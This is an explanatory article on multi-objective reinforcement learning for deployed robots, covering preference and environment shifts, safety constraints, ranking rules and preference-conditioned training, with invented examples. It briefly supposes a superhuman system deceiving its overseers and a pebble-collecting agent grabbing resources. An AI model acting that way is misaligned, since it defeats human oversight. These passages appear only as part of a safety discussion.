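# Adjusting deployed policies with multi-objective reinforcement learning when conditions change

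## What adjusting a deployed policy means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Its designers usually score it with a single number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps separate scores for, say, speed, cost and harm, so that people can change the balance between them after training. This is useful once the system is deployed, because users' priorities change, and so do streets, weather and equipment. Adjusting to new priorities is quite a different problem from adjusting to new conditions.

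### One robot, several scores

A robot that delivers parcels along city pavements is always in some state, which includes its location, its battery level and the people walking nearby. In each state it takes an action, such as a new speed or steering angle. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores the step it just took. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which here is one day's round. Designers usually give later rewards less weight by applying a discount factor, γ, slightly below one. The policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. Training changes this rule to raise the expected return.

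When a policy is trained on a single reward number, someone must decide beforehand how many minutes of delay are as bad as one minor injury. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe the usual process: an engineer guesses at some numbers, trains the agent, watches what it does, and changes the numbers if the behaviour looks wrong. They object that the engineer sees only a few of the possible trade-offs and makes a choice that belongs to the people who live with the result. A single score also makes the agent's behaviour hard to explain afterwards. In their example, a robot smashes a vase, and a single-score agent can report only that swerving would have lowered its score by 3.451 points. With separate scores, the owner could learn that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance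 of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and could dispute either estimate.

The standard model for this is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a discount factor, and a reward function that returns a vector, with one entry per objective. Only the vector separates it from the ordinary single-objective model. The value vector of a policy π is its expected return on each objective, listed separately. Its entry for objective i is

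$$V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards on that objective at successive steps, and the expectation averages over everything that may happen when the agent follows π. The expectation depends on the transition function, although the formula doesn't show it, and this dependence causes most of the problems later.

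Suppose the robot's operator has trained four policies, and dry-weather trials give these daily averages (the numbers are invented, and ignore discounting):

| Policy | Hours to finish the round | Near-contacts with pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 4 | 8 |
| Steady | 5 | 3 |
| Careful | 8 | 1 |
| Hesitant | 6 | 4 |

Both columns count costs, so the value vectors are the negatives: (−4, −8) for Brisk, and so on. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

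$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_{P} \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff (\forall i: V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'}) \wedge (\exists i: V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'})$$

Steady dominates Hesitant because it is both faster and gentler. This is the only pair in which one policy dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors that no other vector dominates, which here are those of Brisk, Steady and Careful.

Choosing among those three requires a preference, which the model doesn't supply. The simplest way to state one is to give each objective a weight and add up the weighted scores. With a weight of 0.1 on near-contacts and 0.9 on time, Brisk scores best, at −4.4. Steady scores best at equal weights, and Careful does with a weight of 0.8 on near-contacts. Hesitant doesn't score best at any weights, so an operator can delete it. The remaining three form a coverage set, which means that whatever the weights,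 one of them is the best of the four.

### Changed wishes and changed conditions

A preference shift is a change in how much people value each objective, with the environment unchanged. Suppose the operator is running Brisk and, after residents complain, raises the weight on near-contacts from 0.1 to 0.8. The pavements and pedestrians are the same, so every number in the table still holds. Brisk now scores −7.2 and Careful −2.4, so the operator loads Careful without any new training. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, count this as a key advantage of keeping many policies, since an agent with one fixed score would have to retrain.

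An environment shift changes the situations the robot meets, what it observes, or what its actions lead to. The depot might move across town, so that each round starts in streets the robot seldom saw in training. Slush might coat the camera, or ice might double the braking distance. In *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) use a similar list from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021): variation in starting states, dynamics, observations and rewards. Teoh and colleagues mostly set observations aside, because a changed view doesn't alter the underlying decision problem, and so doesn't alter the best possible trade-offs. That is sensible for a benchmark, but the policy of a robot with slush on its lens may no longer achieve any of those trade-offs.

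The literature distinguishes changes in preferences from changes in dynamics. Hayes and colleagues note that when preferences change, the decision process stays the same. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "task generalisation" for the ability to cope with a new reward function and "dynamics generalisation" for the ability to cope with new consequences of actions. A change of weights counts as a change of reward function, since new weights on the same objectives amount to a new single-number reward.

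Suppose the pavement freezes. Brisk now takes 5 hours and has 20 near-contacts, Steady takes 6 and has 12, and Careful takes 9 and has 9, because all three brake at distances they learned on dry ground. Hesitant stops whenever anyone comes within five metres, which was unnecessary in summer. On ice it takes 7 hours and has 2 near-contacts, and at equal weights it beats the other three by a wide margin, but the operator had already deleted it. The stored table is also out of date, and it contains no sign of the change. An operator who responds to the ice by putting more weight on near-contacts will load Careful, expecting one near-contact a day, when it now has nine.

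A stored set of policies can handle a change in preferences directly, but a change in the environment only by luck or with further work. Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu (2023), in *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, make the general point that methods for building coverage sets assume fixed dynamics, so the set has to be optimised again when the dynamics change.

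An agent that has learned a range of trade-offs can happen to have one that suits new physics, even though nobody's wishes have changed. Teoh and colleagues trained agents on a simulated hopping robot while varying its physical parameters from episode to episode, then tested them in several environments. On normal ground, one agent did best with a trade-off that put more weight on forward speed, and the robot leaned into its hops. On a slippery floor, the same agent did best with more weight on keeping the torso high, and the robot stayed upright. An agent trained on one fixed score had learned a single behaviour for all conditions and failed in the harsh ones. However, these agents had practised under varied conditions, and the researchers found the right trade-off by trying many of them in each test environment and keeping the one with the best score. A robot on a pavement with people on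 it may not be able to run such trials safely.

In each environment, they compared the range of trade-offs that each agent achieved with a reference front, where a score of 1 means the agent's trade-offs cover as wide a range as the reference. Even the best algorithm scored only 0.66 in a simple moon-landing task and 0.07 in a version of Super Mario Bros.

More recent work shows the same asymmetry. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained one large policy that takes the preference as an input. It handles preferences that were missing from its training data with no further training. For a new control task it needs a small number of recorded runs from that task first. (A new task in their experiments is a robot-control environment held out of training altogether, which is a bigger jump than ice on a familiar street.)

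The two shifts can also happen together. Yang and colleagues mention that people may want a robot to move fast when energy is plentiful and economically when it is scarce. If cold weather makes the delivery robot's actions drain more of its battery, the operator may well start to care more about energy. The stored energy figures will then be wrong too, even though only the operator's preferences appear to have changed.

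### Adjusting after the fact

The idea of "retroactive adjustment" goes back to a scenario that Hayes and colleagues call "review and adjust", though the term is not the name of an established algorithm. A user picks a policy from a coverage set, reviews the choice before execution, and picks again if their preferences have changed. The review can also reveal a fault in the objectives themselves. In their example, an agent controls city traffic, with pollution as one of its objectives. A map of the pollution that results from its policies shows high levels around a school, so the pollution objective is split in two, one for the city overall and one for sensitive places. Reweighting the stored scores could not have solved this problem, because none of them measured the air outside the school. Even when only preferences change, then, adjusting the policy is easy only if what people now care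 about is already an objective.

The word "retroactive" comes from *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024), not from Hayes and colleagues. Harland and colleagues extend the scenario so that the agent itself watches the user's reactions and picks the next policy. They acknowledge that the agent learns of a mismatch from the user's displeasure, so the unwanted behaviour has to happen first, and that each correction fits the previous interaction, which leaves the system "one step behind". They think some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can know a new user's preferences perfectly before the first meeting. They recommend predicting what can be predicted, correcting the rest afterwards, and adding explanations and some way of making amends.

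Retroactive adjustment corrects a policy after a problem appears. That delay wastes an afternoon if the robot is too slow, but it is much more serious if the robot hits people. In that case the policy is corrected only after someone is injured, so something else has to prevent the first injury.

Broadly, adjusting a deployed policy means changing its behaviour in any way after deployment in response to what people observed in use. There are three ways to do this. Switching replaces the running policy with another trained one, as when the operator goes from Brisk to Careful. Steering keeps the policy's parameters fixed and changes which of its proposed actions are carried out. For example, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a filter that reweights or rejects candidate actions according to their predicted cost. Updating changes the parameters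 or trains a new policy, as in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds new trade-offs out of existing policies that each specialise in one objective.

### Four things "safe" can mean

Whether the robot stays safe after an adjustment depends on which safety property the person adjusting it has in mind. There are at least four kinds.

A limit on average harm caps the expected total, so good days can make up for bad ones. If the cap is two near-contacts a day, Careful passes in dry weather and Steady fails. The operator can read this off the stored value vectors, but the same vectors give the wrong answer on ice.

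A limit in every episode is much stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it as a total cost that stays within a threshold ξ with probability 1, which leaves no chance of exceeding it:

$$\Pr\left(c_0 + \gamma_c c_1 + \gamma_c^2 c_2 + \dots + \gamma_c^H c_H > \xi\right) = 0$$

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the harm done at each step up to the last, H, and γ_c is a discount factor for harm. A softer version, in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), allows the total to exceed the threshold with some small probability. Value vectors are no help with either version, because they hold only averages. A robot that averages one near-contact a day might have none for twenty-nine days and thirty on the next. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter: a relaxed employer minds only habitual lateness, while a strict one fines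 every late arrival, and the two call for different ways of planning the journey.

A limit on an average can guarantee a limit on a probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a limit for an episode of N steps. It assigns 1 − δ/N to each unsafe step and −δ/N to each safe step, and requires the expected total to be zero or less. Ignoring discounting, the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of having at least one. However, a policy can meet the probability limit without meeting the limit on the average. For example, a robot that strays into the road on one round in 200 and stays there for ten steps has a 0.5% chance of an unsafe round, which is within a δ of 1%, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, five times the limit.

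A forbidden action is one that the robot must never take at any step, whatever the gain, such as driving into the road. Engineers can enforce this rule outside the policy, with a mask that removes the action from the available choices or a shield that intercepts it. Since the mask isn't part of any particular policy, it can stay in place when the operator switches policies. However, blocking the command to drive into the road doesn't prevent the environment from causing the same outcome, for example if the robot slides into the road.

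A small example in *ProSh* (2025) shows that these three properties permit different behaviour. The example limits the average cost to 0.5. The best policy under that limit takes a risky action half the time, for an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. A shield that blocks the risky action rules this policy out. A limit on the cost of each run also rules it out, because one of the paths that begins with the risky action costs more than 0.5.

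An operator also can't always settle on one timescale. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) consider workers who handle toxic substances. A large dose in one day, the total over a month and the average over years can each cause separate harm. They argue that an employer has to monitor all three at once, and that existing multi-objective methods each apply a non-linear measure of harm on only one timescale.

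The fourth kind is a learned tendency, such as refusing harmful requests. If the delivery robot takes spoken instructions, it should refuse to follow a child home. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes safe policies as ones that keep expected, probabilistic or state-wise quantities within limits. A tendency to refuse fits none of these very well, because nobody can list every harmful request in advance and attach a cost to it. Such tendencies are more familiar from language models, and Vamplew and colleagues cite work that tunes these models on harmfulness, helpfulness and humour as separate objectives. Training encodes the tendency in the policy's parameters, with no mask or threshold to enforce it. An update that aims only to shorten delivery rounds changes those same parameters.

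## Choosing objectives and deciding how to weigh them

Before training starts, designers choose which quantities to score and a rule for ranking policies by their scores. The rule determines how much extra harm an operator can allow by changing a weight after deployment.

Suppose a hospital has a robot that carries supplies between wards. Its designers score speed, in deliveries an hour, and harm, in bumps into people per day. They have trained four policies and measured these averages on a dry floor (the numbers are invented):

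| Policy | Speed | Negative harm | Total at equal weights | Total at 0.8 speed, 0.2 harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −4 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| B | 8 | −1 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| D | 6.5 | −0.9 | 2.8 | 5.02 |

All four are on the Pareto front, because each step from C to D to B to A increases both speed and harm.

### Three rules for ranking policies

The simplest rule is the weighted sum, which the delivery robot's operator used:

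$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Engineers like it because the total behaves like an ordinary reward, so standard algorithms can train on it. Equal weights choose B, and weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on harm choose A. The choice flips at a speed weight of 0.6, so an operator who nudges the weight from 0.59 to 0.61 gets a robot that bumps into people four times as often. (C wins below 0.25.)

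In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much extra speed makes up for a given amount of harm. With a weight of 0.8 on deliveries per hour and 0.2 on bumps per day, one extra delivery an hour makes up for four extra bumps a day. Putting more weight on harm raises the gain in speed required, but as long as speed has any weight, a large enough gain can make up for any amount of harm. A later change of weights can therefore sacrifice safety for speed.

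The trade-off set by the weights also depends on the units. If the staff count bumps per ten days, the harm scores become −40, −10, 0 and −9, and C scores best under equal weights. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) think weights work well when, for example, every objective has a monetary value, but are hard to set for a mixture of money, time and carbon emissions.

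No set of weights gives D the highest score. The average of B's and C's vectors is (6.5, −0.5), which is as fast as D and less harmful. If harm has any weight, this average scores higher than D, and the better of B and C scores at least as high as the average. If harm has no weight, B beats D because it is faster. Maximizing a weighted sum can select only policies on what Hayes and colleagues call the convex hull, and D is not on it because it lies below the line between B and C.

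An operator who can accept random mixing doesn't need D, because tossing a coin each morning to choose between B and C gives better results on average. Hayes and colleagues confirm more generally that, where such mixing is acceptable, the policies that weighted sums can find are enough to build a best policy for any preference that never penalises improvement. They also give cases where mixing isn't acceptable. Patients would object to a random choice of medicine, and nobody should consider a reservoir policy that has some chance of emptying the lake and flooding a town.

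A different rule is to maximise one objective under limits on the others:

$$\max_{\pi} V_{\text{speed}}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\text{harm}}^{\pi} \ge -d$$

where d is the most harm the hospital will accept. A limit of 2 chooses B. A limit of 0.95 rules out B and chooses D, which no weights could do. Harm has no weight here, so there is no price to change. If the designers add energy use as a third objective, the operator can shift weight between speed and energy all day without going over the limit.

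However, a limit gives no weight to harm below it. Under a limit of 2 bumps a day, a policy worth (8.1, −2) would replace B, doubling the bumps for a tenth of a delivery more an hour, whereas equal weights would keep B. And because the limit applies to an average, a mix of policies can meet it even if one of them exceeds it. Running A one day in three and B on the other two averages about 8.7 deliveries an hour and exactly 2 bumps a day. This mix meets the limit and is faster than B, but it regularly uses a policy that the limit was meant to exclude.

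A limit also can't be used to choose a policy when every policy breaks it. Suppose the hospital never trained C and wants at most 0.5 bumps a day. No policy meets that limit, but the robot still has to do something. This could happen once the floor gets wet and all the harm figures change.

Thresholded lexicographic ordering does give an answer. The designers list the objectives by importance and set a threshold τ for each except the last. Any score above its threshold counts as equal to the threshold, and policies are then compared like words in a dictionary, starting with the most important objective:

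$$\mathbf{u} >^{\tau} \mathbf{v} \iff \exists i: \ \min(u_j, \tau_j) = \min(v_j, \tau_j) \ \text{for all } j < i, \ \text{ and } \ \min(u_i, \tau_i) > \min(v_i, \tau_i)$$

The last objective has no ceiling, so *gTLO* (2022) sets its threshold to infinity. If harm comes first with a threshold of −2, A stays at −4 and the other three policies all count as −2, so A comes last and speed breaks the tie in favour of B. With a threshold of −0.95, the ordering chooses D. So far, these choices match those of the limit rule. In the hospital without C, the ordering with a threshold of −0.5 chooses D, the gentlest policy available.

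The two rules are closely related. Tercan and Prabhu point out that one can solve a thresholded problem as a series of limit problems, adding limits in order of importance until no policy can meet them all. The order matters only when the limits conflict. As with a plain limit, changing the weights of less important objectives can't affect the protected one. Someone would have to move the threshold or change the order, which is at least a more visible decision than nudging a weight. (Harland and colleagues use thresholds in an agent that apologises and changes policy when its user is displeased.)

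Some researchers replace the threshold with a slack, which is a permitted shortfall from the best achievable score. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller who must arrive within 30 minutes has a threshold, and one who will accept a trip 20% slower than the fastest possible has a slack. The difference matters for safety when conditions change, because the limit set by a slack moves with the best achievable score. Suppose the hospital allows one bump a day more than the gentlest policy. If that policy has no bumps on a dry floor and three on a wet one, the limit rises from one to four, though nobody decided to accept more injuries. A fixed threshold would stay at one, and the operator would find out that no policy meets it on the wet floor.

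Setting a threshold doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will meet it. Most attempts adapt Q-learning, a method that estimates, for each action in each state, the total score still to come. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the usual scheme, in which the agent keeps only the actions with the best clipped estimate on the first objective, then narrows those down using the second, and so on. These estimates leave out the score so far. If a robot is allowed two bumps a day and has already had two by noon, a plan with two more that afternoon still looks acceptable. Tercan and Prabhu report that these methods perform very poorly in most cases, and identify a common type of task on which they fail, where the main objective is to reach a goal and the others score the route.

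Hayes and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to include the scores so far in the state. Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the policy's parameters directly. Each step improves the most important objective still below its threshold, in a direction chosen to avoid worsening more important ones. They demonstrated this on the problems that Q-learning had failed to solve. Regardless of the method, an operator should measure a trained policy's harm before relying on its threshold.

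### Good averages and bad days

All three rules so far rank policies by their average scores. Suppose the robot serves two wards, with a separate score for each ward's deliveries, and the hospital judges the robot by the ward it serves worse. The utility (the single number that summarises how good an outcome is) is then the smaller of the two scores. Policy X picks one ward at random each morning and spends the whole day there, giving (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance. Policy Y always gives (4, 4).

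The hospital can average first and then apply the utility, or apply the utility to each day and then average. Hayes and colleagues call these the scalarised expected return (SER) and the expected scalarised return (ESR):

$$\text{SER} = u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right]\right), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right)\right]$$

Under the first criterion, X averages (5, 5) and scores 5, while Y scores 4. Under the second, X scores 0 because it leaves one ward with nothing every day, while Y still scores 4. X is the better policy if the robot carries spare bed linen, which a ward can stockpile, but a very bad one if it carries medicine. Hayes and colleagues recommend the second criterion when the result of a single run matters to someone, such as a patient who gets one chance at a treatment.

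The two criteria always agree for a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so no choice of weights can penalise bad days beyond their effect on the averages.

An operator who cares about single days needs more than the stored averages. Training is also harder, because the best action now depends on what has already happened that day. Hayes and colleagues, writing in 2021, describe methods that handle this by scoring whole episodes. However, most research judges policies by their average results, and at that time nobody had defined a coverage set for judging them by single days. An operator who wanted to store several policies, each suited to a different view of bad days, therefore had little theory to work from.

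### Whether one reward number is enough

A utility function already turns several scores into one number, so that number could perhaps serve as the agent's reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to find them again, and planning to decide where to hide them. The paper adds that one reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

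Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations miss some of the best trade-offs, as happened with D, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. They also reject the suggestion that multi-objective methods are a special case. They argue that an agent built for vector rewards can also handle a single reward, which is a vector with one entry, whereas reducing a vector to one number loses information.

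Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a reward depending only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a rule over several objectives only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, no such reward reproduces a lexicographic ordering, a limit on one objective, or a rule that judges policies by their worst score. Intuitively, to keep the worse-served ward's total high, the robot has to know which of the two wards has had fewer deliveries so far, and the current state may not include that.

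However, Skalse and Abate note in the same paper that for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy optimal. An engineer who knows exactly what D does could therefore reward the robot for doing it. Skalse and Abate consider this a weak sense of expressing a task, because in complex environments training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. A reward written to produce D is also useless for later adjustment, since it doesn't specify what to do when the limit changes.

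Silver and colleagues can partly answer the proof, because in their general setting the environment issues the reward and can depend on the whole history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which conditions preferences between gambles over histories must meet for a single reward to represent them. Any two gambles must be comparable, and the preferences must not form a cycle. Independence requires that mixing both options with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference. Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If all four conditions hold, a reward exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. A fifth condition allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone. It requires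 that putting the same step before two futures scales the difference in their value by a fixed discount for that step.

A limit on average harm breaks independence, as the hospital table shows. With a limit of 2, C is better than A, because A has 4 bumps a day. This preference reverses if a coin toss decides whether to run the chosen policy on heads or C on tails. Running A on heads and C on tails averages (7.5, −2), which meets the limit and is faster than running C all the time. Giving strict priority to avoiding harm breaks continuity instead, because no gain in speed can make up for even a tiny added chance of injury.

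This could mean that a single reward is too crude for safety limits, or that limits on averages are an odd way to express what people want. I think the second reading has some merit, because the coin toss meets the limit only by causing twice the permitted harm on half the days. A large fixed penalty for every day with more than two bumps would satisfy the first four conditions, and a single reward could express it if the state included a count of the day's bumps. But a large enough gain in speed could still outweigh a fixed penalty.

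The two sides are also partly arguing about different claims. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis, which is about the abilities that arise from pursuing a reward, from the hypothesis that rewards can represent all goals. A proof that some goals need more than one number doesn't refute the first hypothesis. For adjusting a deployed system, the information lost by combining rewards into one number matters more. In the reply's example, a self-driving car trained on one combined reward needs retraining when fuel becomes much more expensive, whereas separate scores would let it switch policies at once. Separate scores have this advantage even if one number would be enough on any given day.

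### The safety case and its weak points

People have proposed many ethical, legal and safety frameworks for constraining AI. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argue that these frameworks differ but all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that can conflict. They recommend keeping these factors separate in a vector and choosing actions by a non-linear rule, such as one with thresholds.

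The 2021 preprint of *Scalar reward is not enough* warns about maximising a single quantity. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects and ends up inventing technologies and founding a corporation to get more. Vamplew and colleagues liken this to a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes all available resources. Adding a second objective, such as avoiding harm, doesn't remove this danger by itself, because if the designers combine the two in a weighted sum, enough pebbles will still outweigh the harm.

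The stronger argument for separate scores is that they can help a deployed system handle unfamiliar trade-offs. In one of the preprint's examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. With separate scores and an estimate of its own uncertainty, the system can detect that it's unclear which trade-off people want, and hand the decision to a person or shut down. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time to do either, so the system has to act and report the case for review.

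Separate scores also help people find the right fix. If the hospital's staff complain about policy B when the robot has one bump a day, as the table predicts, the operator should choose another policy. If it has four, the estimate is wrong and the robot needs more training. If they complain about noise, which nobody scored, the designers have to add an objective. The preprint argues that attempting oversight is still better than not attempting it, even though a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or be too complex to understand.

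All of this depends on having the right list of objectives. If an objective is missing, like the pollution around the school, nobody can raise its weight or set a threshold for it. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) tried to fill such a gap by learning from examples. In their simulated emergency, an agent shares a small grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The original reward gives credit for time spent at the extinguisher but none for rescuing people. They derived a second reward from 50 demonstrations of rescues, then asked a simulated expert to compare pairs of runs so that the system could learn how to weigh the two rewards. After 10 comparisons the agent rescued everyone, and after 25 it also made good use of the extinguisher.

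The expert in this experiment put rescues strictly first and considered the extinguisher only to break ties, yet an agent trained on a weighted sum learned to do what the expert wanted. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because a weighted sum and a lexicographic rule can have the same best policy even if they rank other policies differently. A more serious limitation is that the demonstrations came from an agent trained to rescue people, so someone had already noticed that this objective was missing. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that technical methods can't decide which values a system should have.

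A badly measured objective is harder to spot, because the list of objectives looks complete. Suppose the robot's bump sensor misses most contacts at high speed and records 1.5 bumps a day for A instead of 4. A now meets a limit of 2 and wins on speed. It also passes a threshold of −2, and at equal weights it scores 4.25 and beats B. Changing the rule doesn't help, because every rule uses the same wrong number.

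Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe in *LEMUR* that multi-objective methods usually assume a well-specified reward for each objective, so the problem of specifying a reward recurs for every one. Their system learns a separate reward from each of several teachers, who compare short clips of behaviour. This allows different people to judge different things. An ordinary operator can tell whether a robot arm put an object in the right place, while assessing long-term wear or safety takes an expert. In simulated control tasks, the system came closer than the alternatives to an agent trained on the true rewards. However, each teacher's judgements follow a weighted sum of rewards that the environment already contains, so these tests can't show what happens when a teacher cares about something those rewards omit. The system also combines the learned rewards by a weighted sum, which means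 that large enough gains on other objectives can outweigh harm.

Then someone other than the engineers has to choose the weights. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) discuss how to include everyone affected. Averaging people's preferences can neglect minorities, and voting is slow and has well-known flaws. They also describe formulas designed for fairness. One sorts people by how well off they are and gives the most weight to the worst off. Another, the Nash social welfare function, takes the geometric mean of everyone's utilities.

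The choice of formula can change who bears the risk. Suppose nine members of staff rate a policy by its speed, and one frail patient rates it at 10 minus twice the number of bumps. Policy A gives the staff 10 each and the patient 2, while policy B gives everyone 8. A scores higher on the ordinary average, by 9.2 to 8, and on the Nash function, by about 8.5 to 8. B scores higher under the extreme version of the sorting formula, which counts only the worst-off person. The hospital therefore has to decide how much the patient counts when it chooses a fairness formula, because mathematics alone can't determine that.

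Giving each person affected their own objective would make such conflicts visible, but in a hospital ward this would require more than four objectives. Vamplew and colleagues note that most studies use two to four, and that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a small number.

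## Training policies that can be chosen or combined later

The hospital has settled on two objectives, speed and harm, but it can't know which weights it will want next winter. Researchers prepare for this by training a separate policy for each of several sets of weights, training one network that takes the weights as an input, combining the forecasts of stored policies in each state, or training one model per objective and blending the models when the robot runs. All four methods rely on the building and the people in it behaving as they did during training. The methods differ most in what the robot does at untried weights.

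### A separate policy for each weight

Whether a set of policies is complete depends on the preferences it has to serve. For weighted sums, the target is a convex coverage set. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, define it as every value vector on the Pareto front that scores best under some weights:

$$\text{CCS} = \{\mathbf{V} \in \mathcal{F} \mid \exists \mathbf{w}: \ \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V} \ge \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}' \ \text{for all } \mathbf{V}' \in \mathcal{F}\}$$

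F is the Pareto front and w is a vector of weights. The hospital's set contains A, B and C but not D, so an operator who later sets a limit of 0.95 bumps a day will have to load C, which makes 1.5 fewer deliveries an hour than D.

A procedure called optimistic linear support picks the weights to train on. The hospital trains first with all the weight on speed, which gives A, and then with nearly all of it on harm, which gives C. Some weight stays on speed because otherwise a robot that never left its dock would score as well as C. A and C tie at a speed weight of about 0.44, where both score 2.2. Training at that weight gives B, which scores 3. B ties with A at a speed weight of 0.6 and with C at 0.25, and training at those two weights produces no better policy. The search stops after five runs with three policies.

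It can stop there because, between two neighbouring ties, the best stored score is a straight line in the weight, while the best achievable score is a straight line or a curve that bends upward. The gap between them is therefore largest at one of the ties, so if there is no gap at the ties, there is none in between. This argument holds only if each run finds the best policy for its weight, which training a deep network doesn't guarantee.

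A stored set of policies behaves predictably at new weights. If the operator moves the speed weight to 0.7, a value not used in training, the robot runs policy A, and the hospital already knows how often A bumps into people. The drawback is that every policy needs its own training run, and the number of policies tends to grow quickly with the number of objectives.

### One network that takes the weights as an input

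*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) studies agents whose objectives change in weight during training. In its game, Minecart, a cart digs up two kinds of ore and burns fuel, and the weights are the day's prices. One agent kept a separate network for each set of prices worth remembering. When prices changed, it copied the stored network that scored best under the new prices and continued training the copy.

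Their main proposal was a single network that takes the state and the objective weights as input and forecasts every objective for each action. The agent takes the action whose forecast has the highest weighted total.

Such a network tends to lose old skills as it trains on new weights. Abels and colleagues therefore trained it on each remembered step twice, once for the current weights and once for weights drawn at random from the past. They also added a second memory of whole runs with widely differing results, so an agent that had spent a long time seeking one ore still had examples of digging the other. Without this second memory, leaving out the past weights increased the final gap between the agent's score and the best possible score from 0.18 to 0.32.

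With the second memory, both agents did well when prices jumped every 50,000 steps, with final shortfalls of 0.063 for the separate networks and 0.068 for the single one. When prices drifted constantly, the separate networks never had time to learn, and their shortfall was 0.71, compared with 0.06 for the single network. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) credits this design with sharing parameters efficiently between policies and allowing weights to change while the agent is running.

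Yang, Sun and Narasimhan improved the training step. Normally, the target for a forecast is the reward just received plus the discounted forecast for the best next action, computed for the same weights. Their method, envelope Q-learning, also searches the forecasts made for other weights:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\mathbf{w}'} \ \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}(s', a, \mathbf{w}')$$

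Here r is the reward vector, s′ is the next state, and Q is the network's forecast. Suppose the robot discovers a back corridor that is both quick and empty while training with weights that favor caution. The envelope step lets this discovery immediately improve the forecasts for weights that favor speed. With the normal step, the robot would have to learn the corridor's value again under those weights. In practice the program searches a random batch of weights, because it can't search them all. It can also reuse any recorded step for any weights, because the outcome of an action doesn't depend on the weights.

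In one test, the agent walks down a branching tree to one of 64 fruits, which contain different amounts of six nutrients. Each fruit is the best choice for some weighting of the nutrients. Envelope Q-learning fell short of the best possible weighted score by 0.6% on average, compared with 1.6% for the earlier kind of conditioned network. Both methods did worse on a tree with 128 fruits. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, envelope Q-learning scored about twice as much as the earlier network.

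These results are averages over random weights, and a good average can hide poor performance in one range of weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives a simple proof. Suppose a change to the network raises its score by one point at 90% of the weights and lowers it by one point at the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, so training favours the change. If that 10% consists of the weights that prioritise avoiding harm almost exclusively, the robot will perform worst at the settings an operator is likely to choose after an accident.

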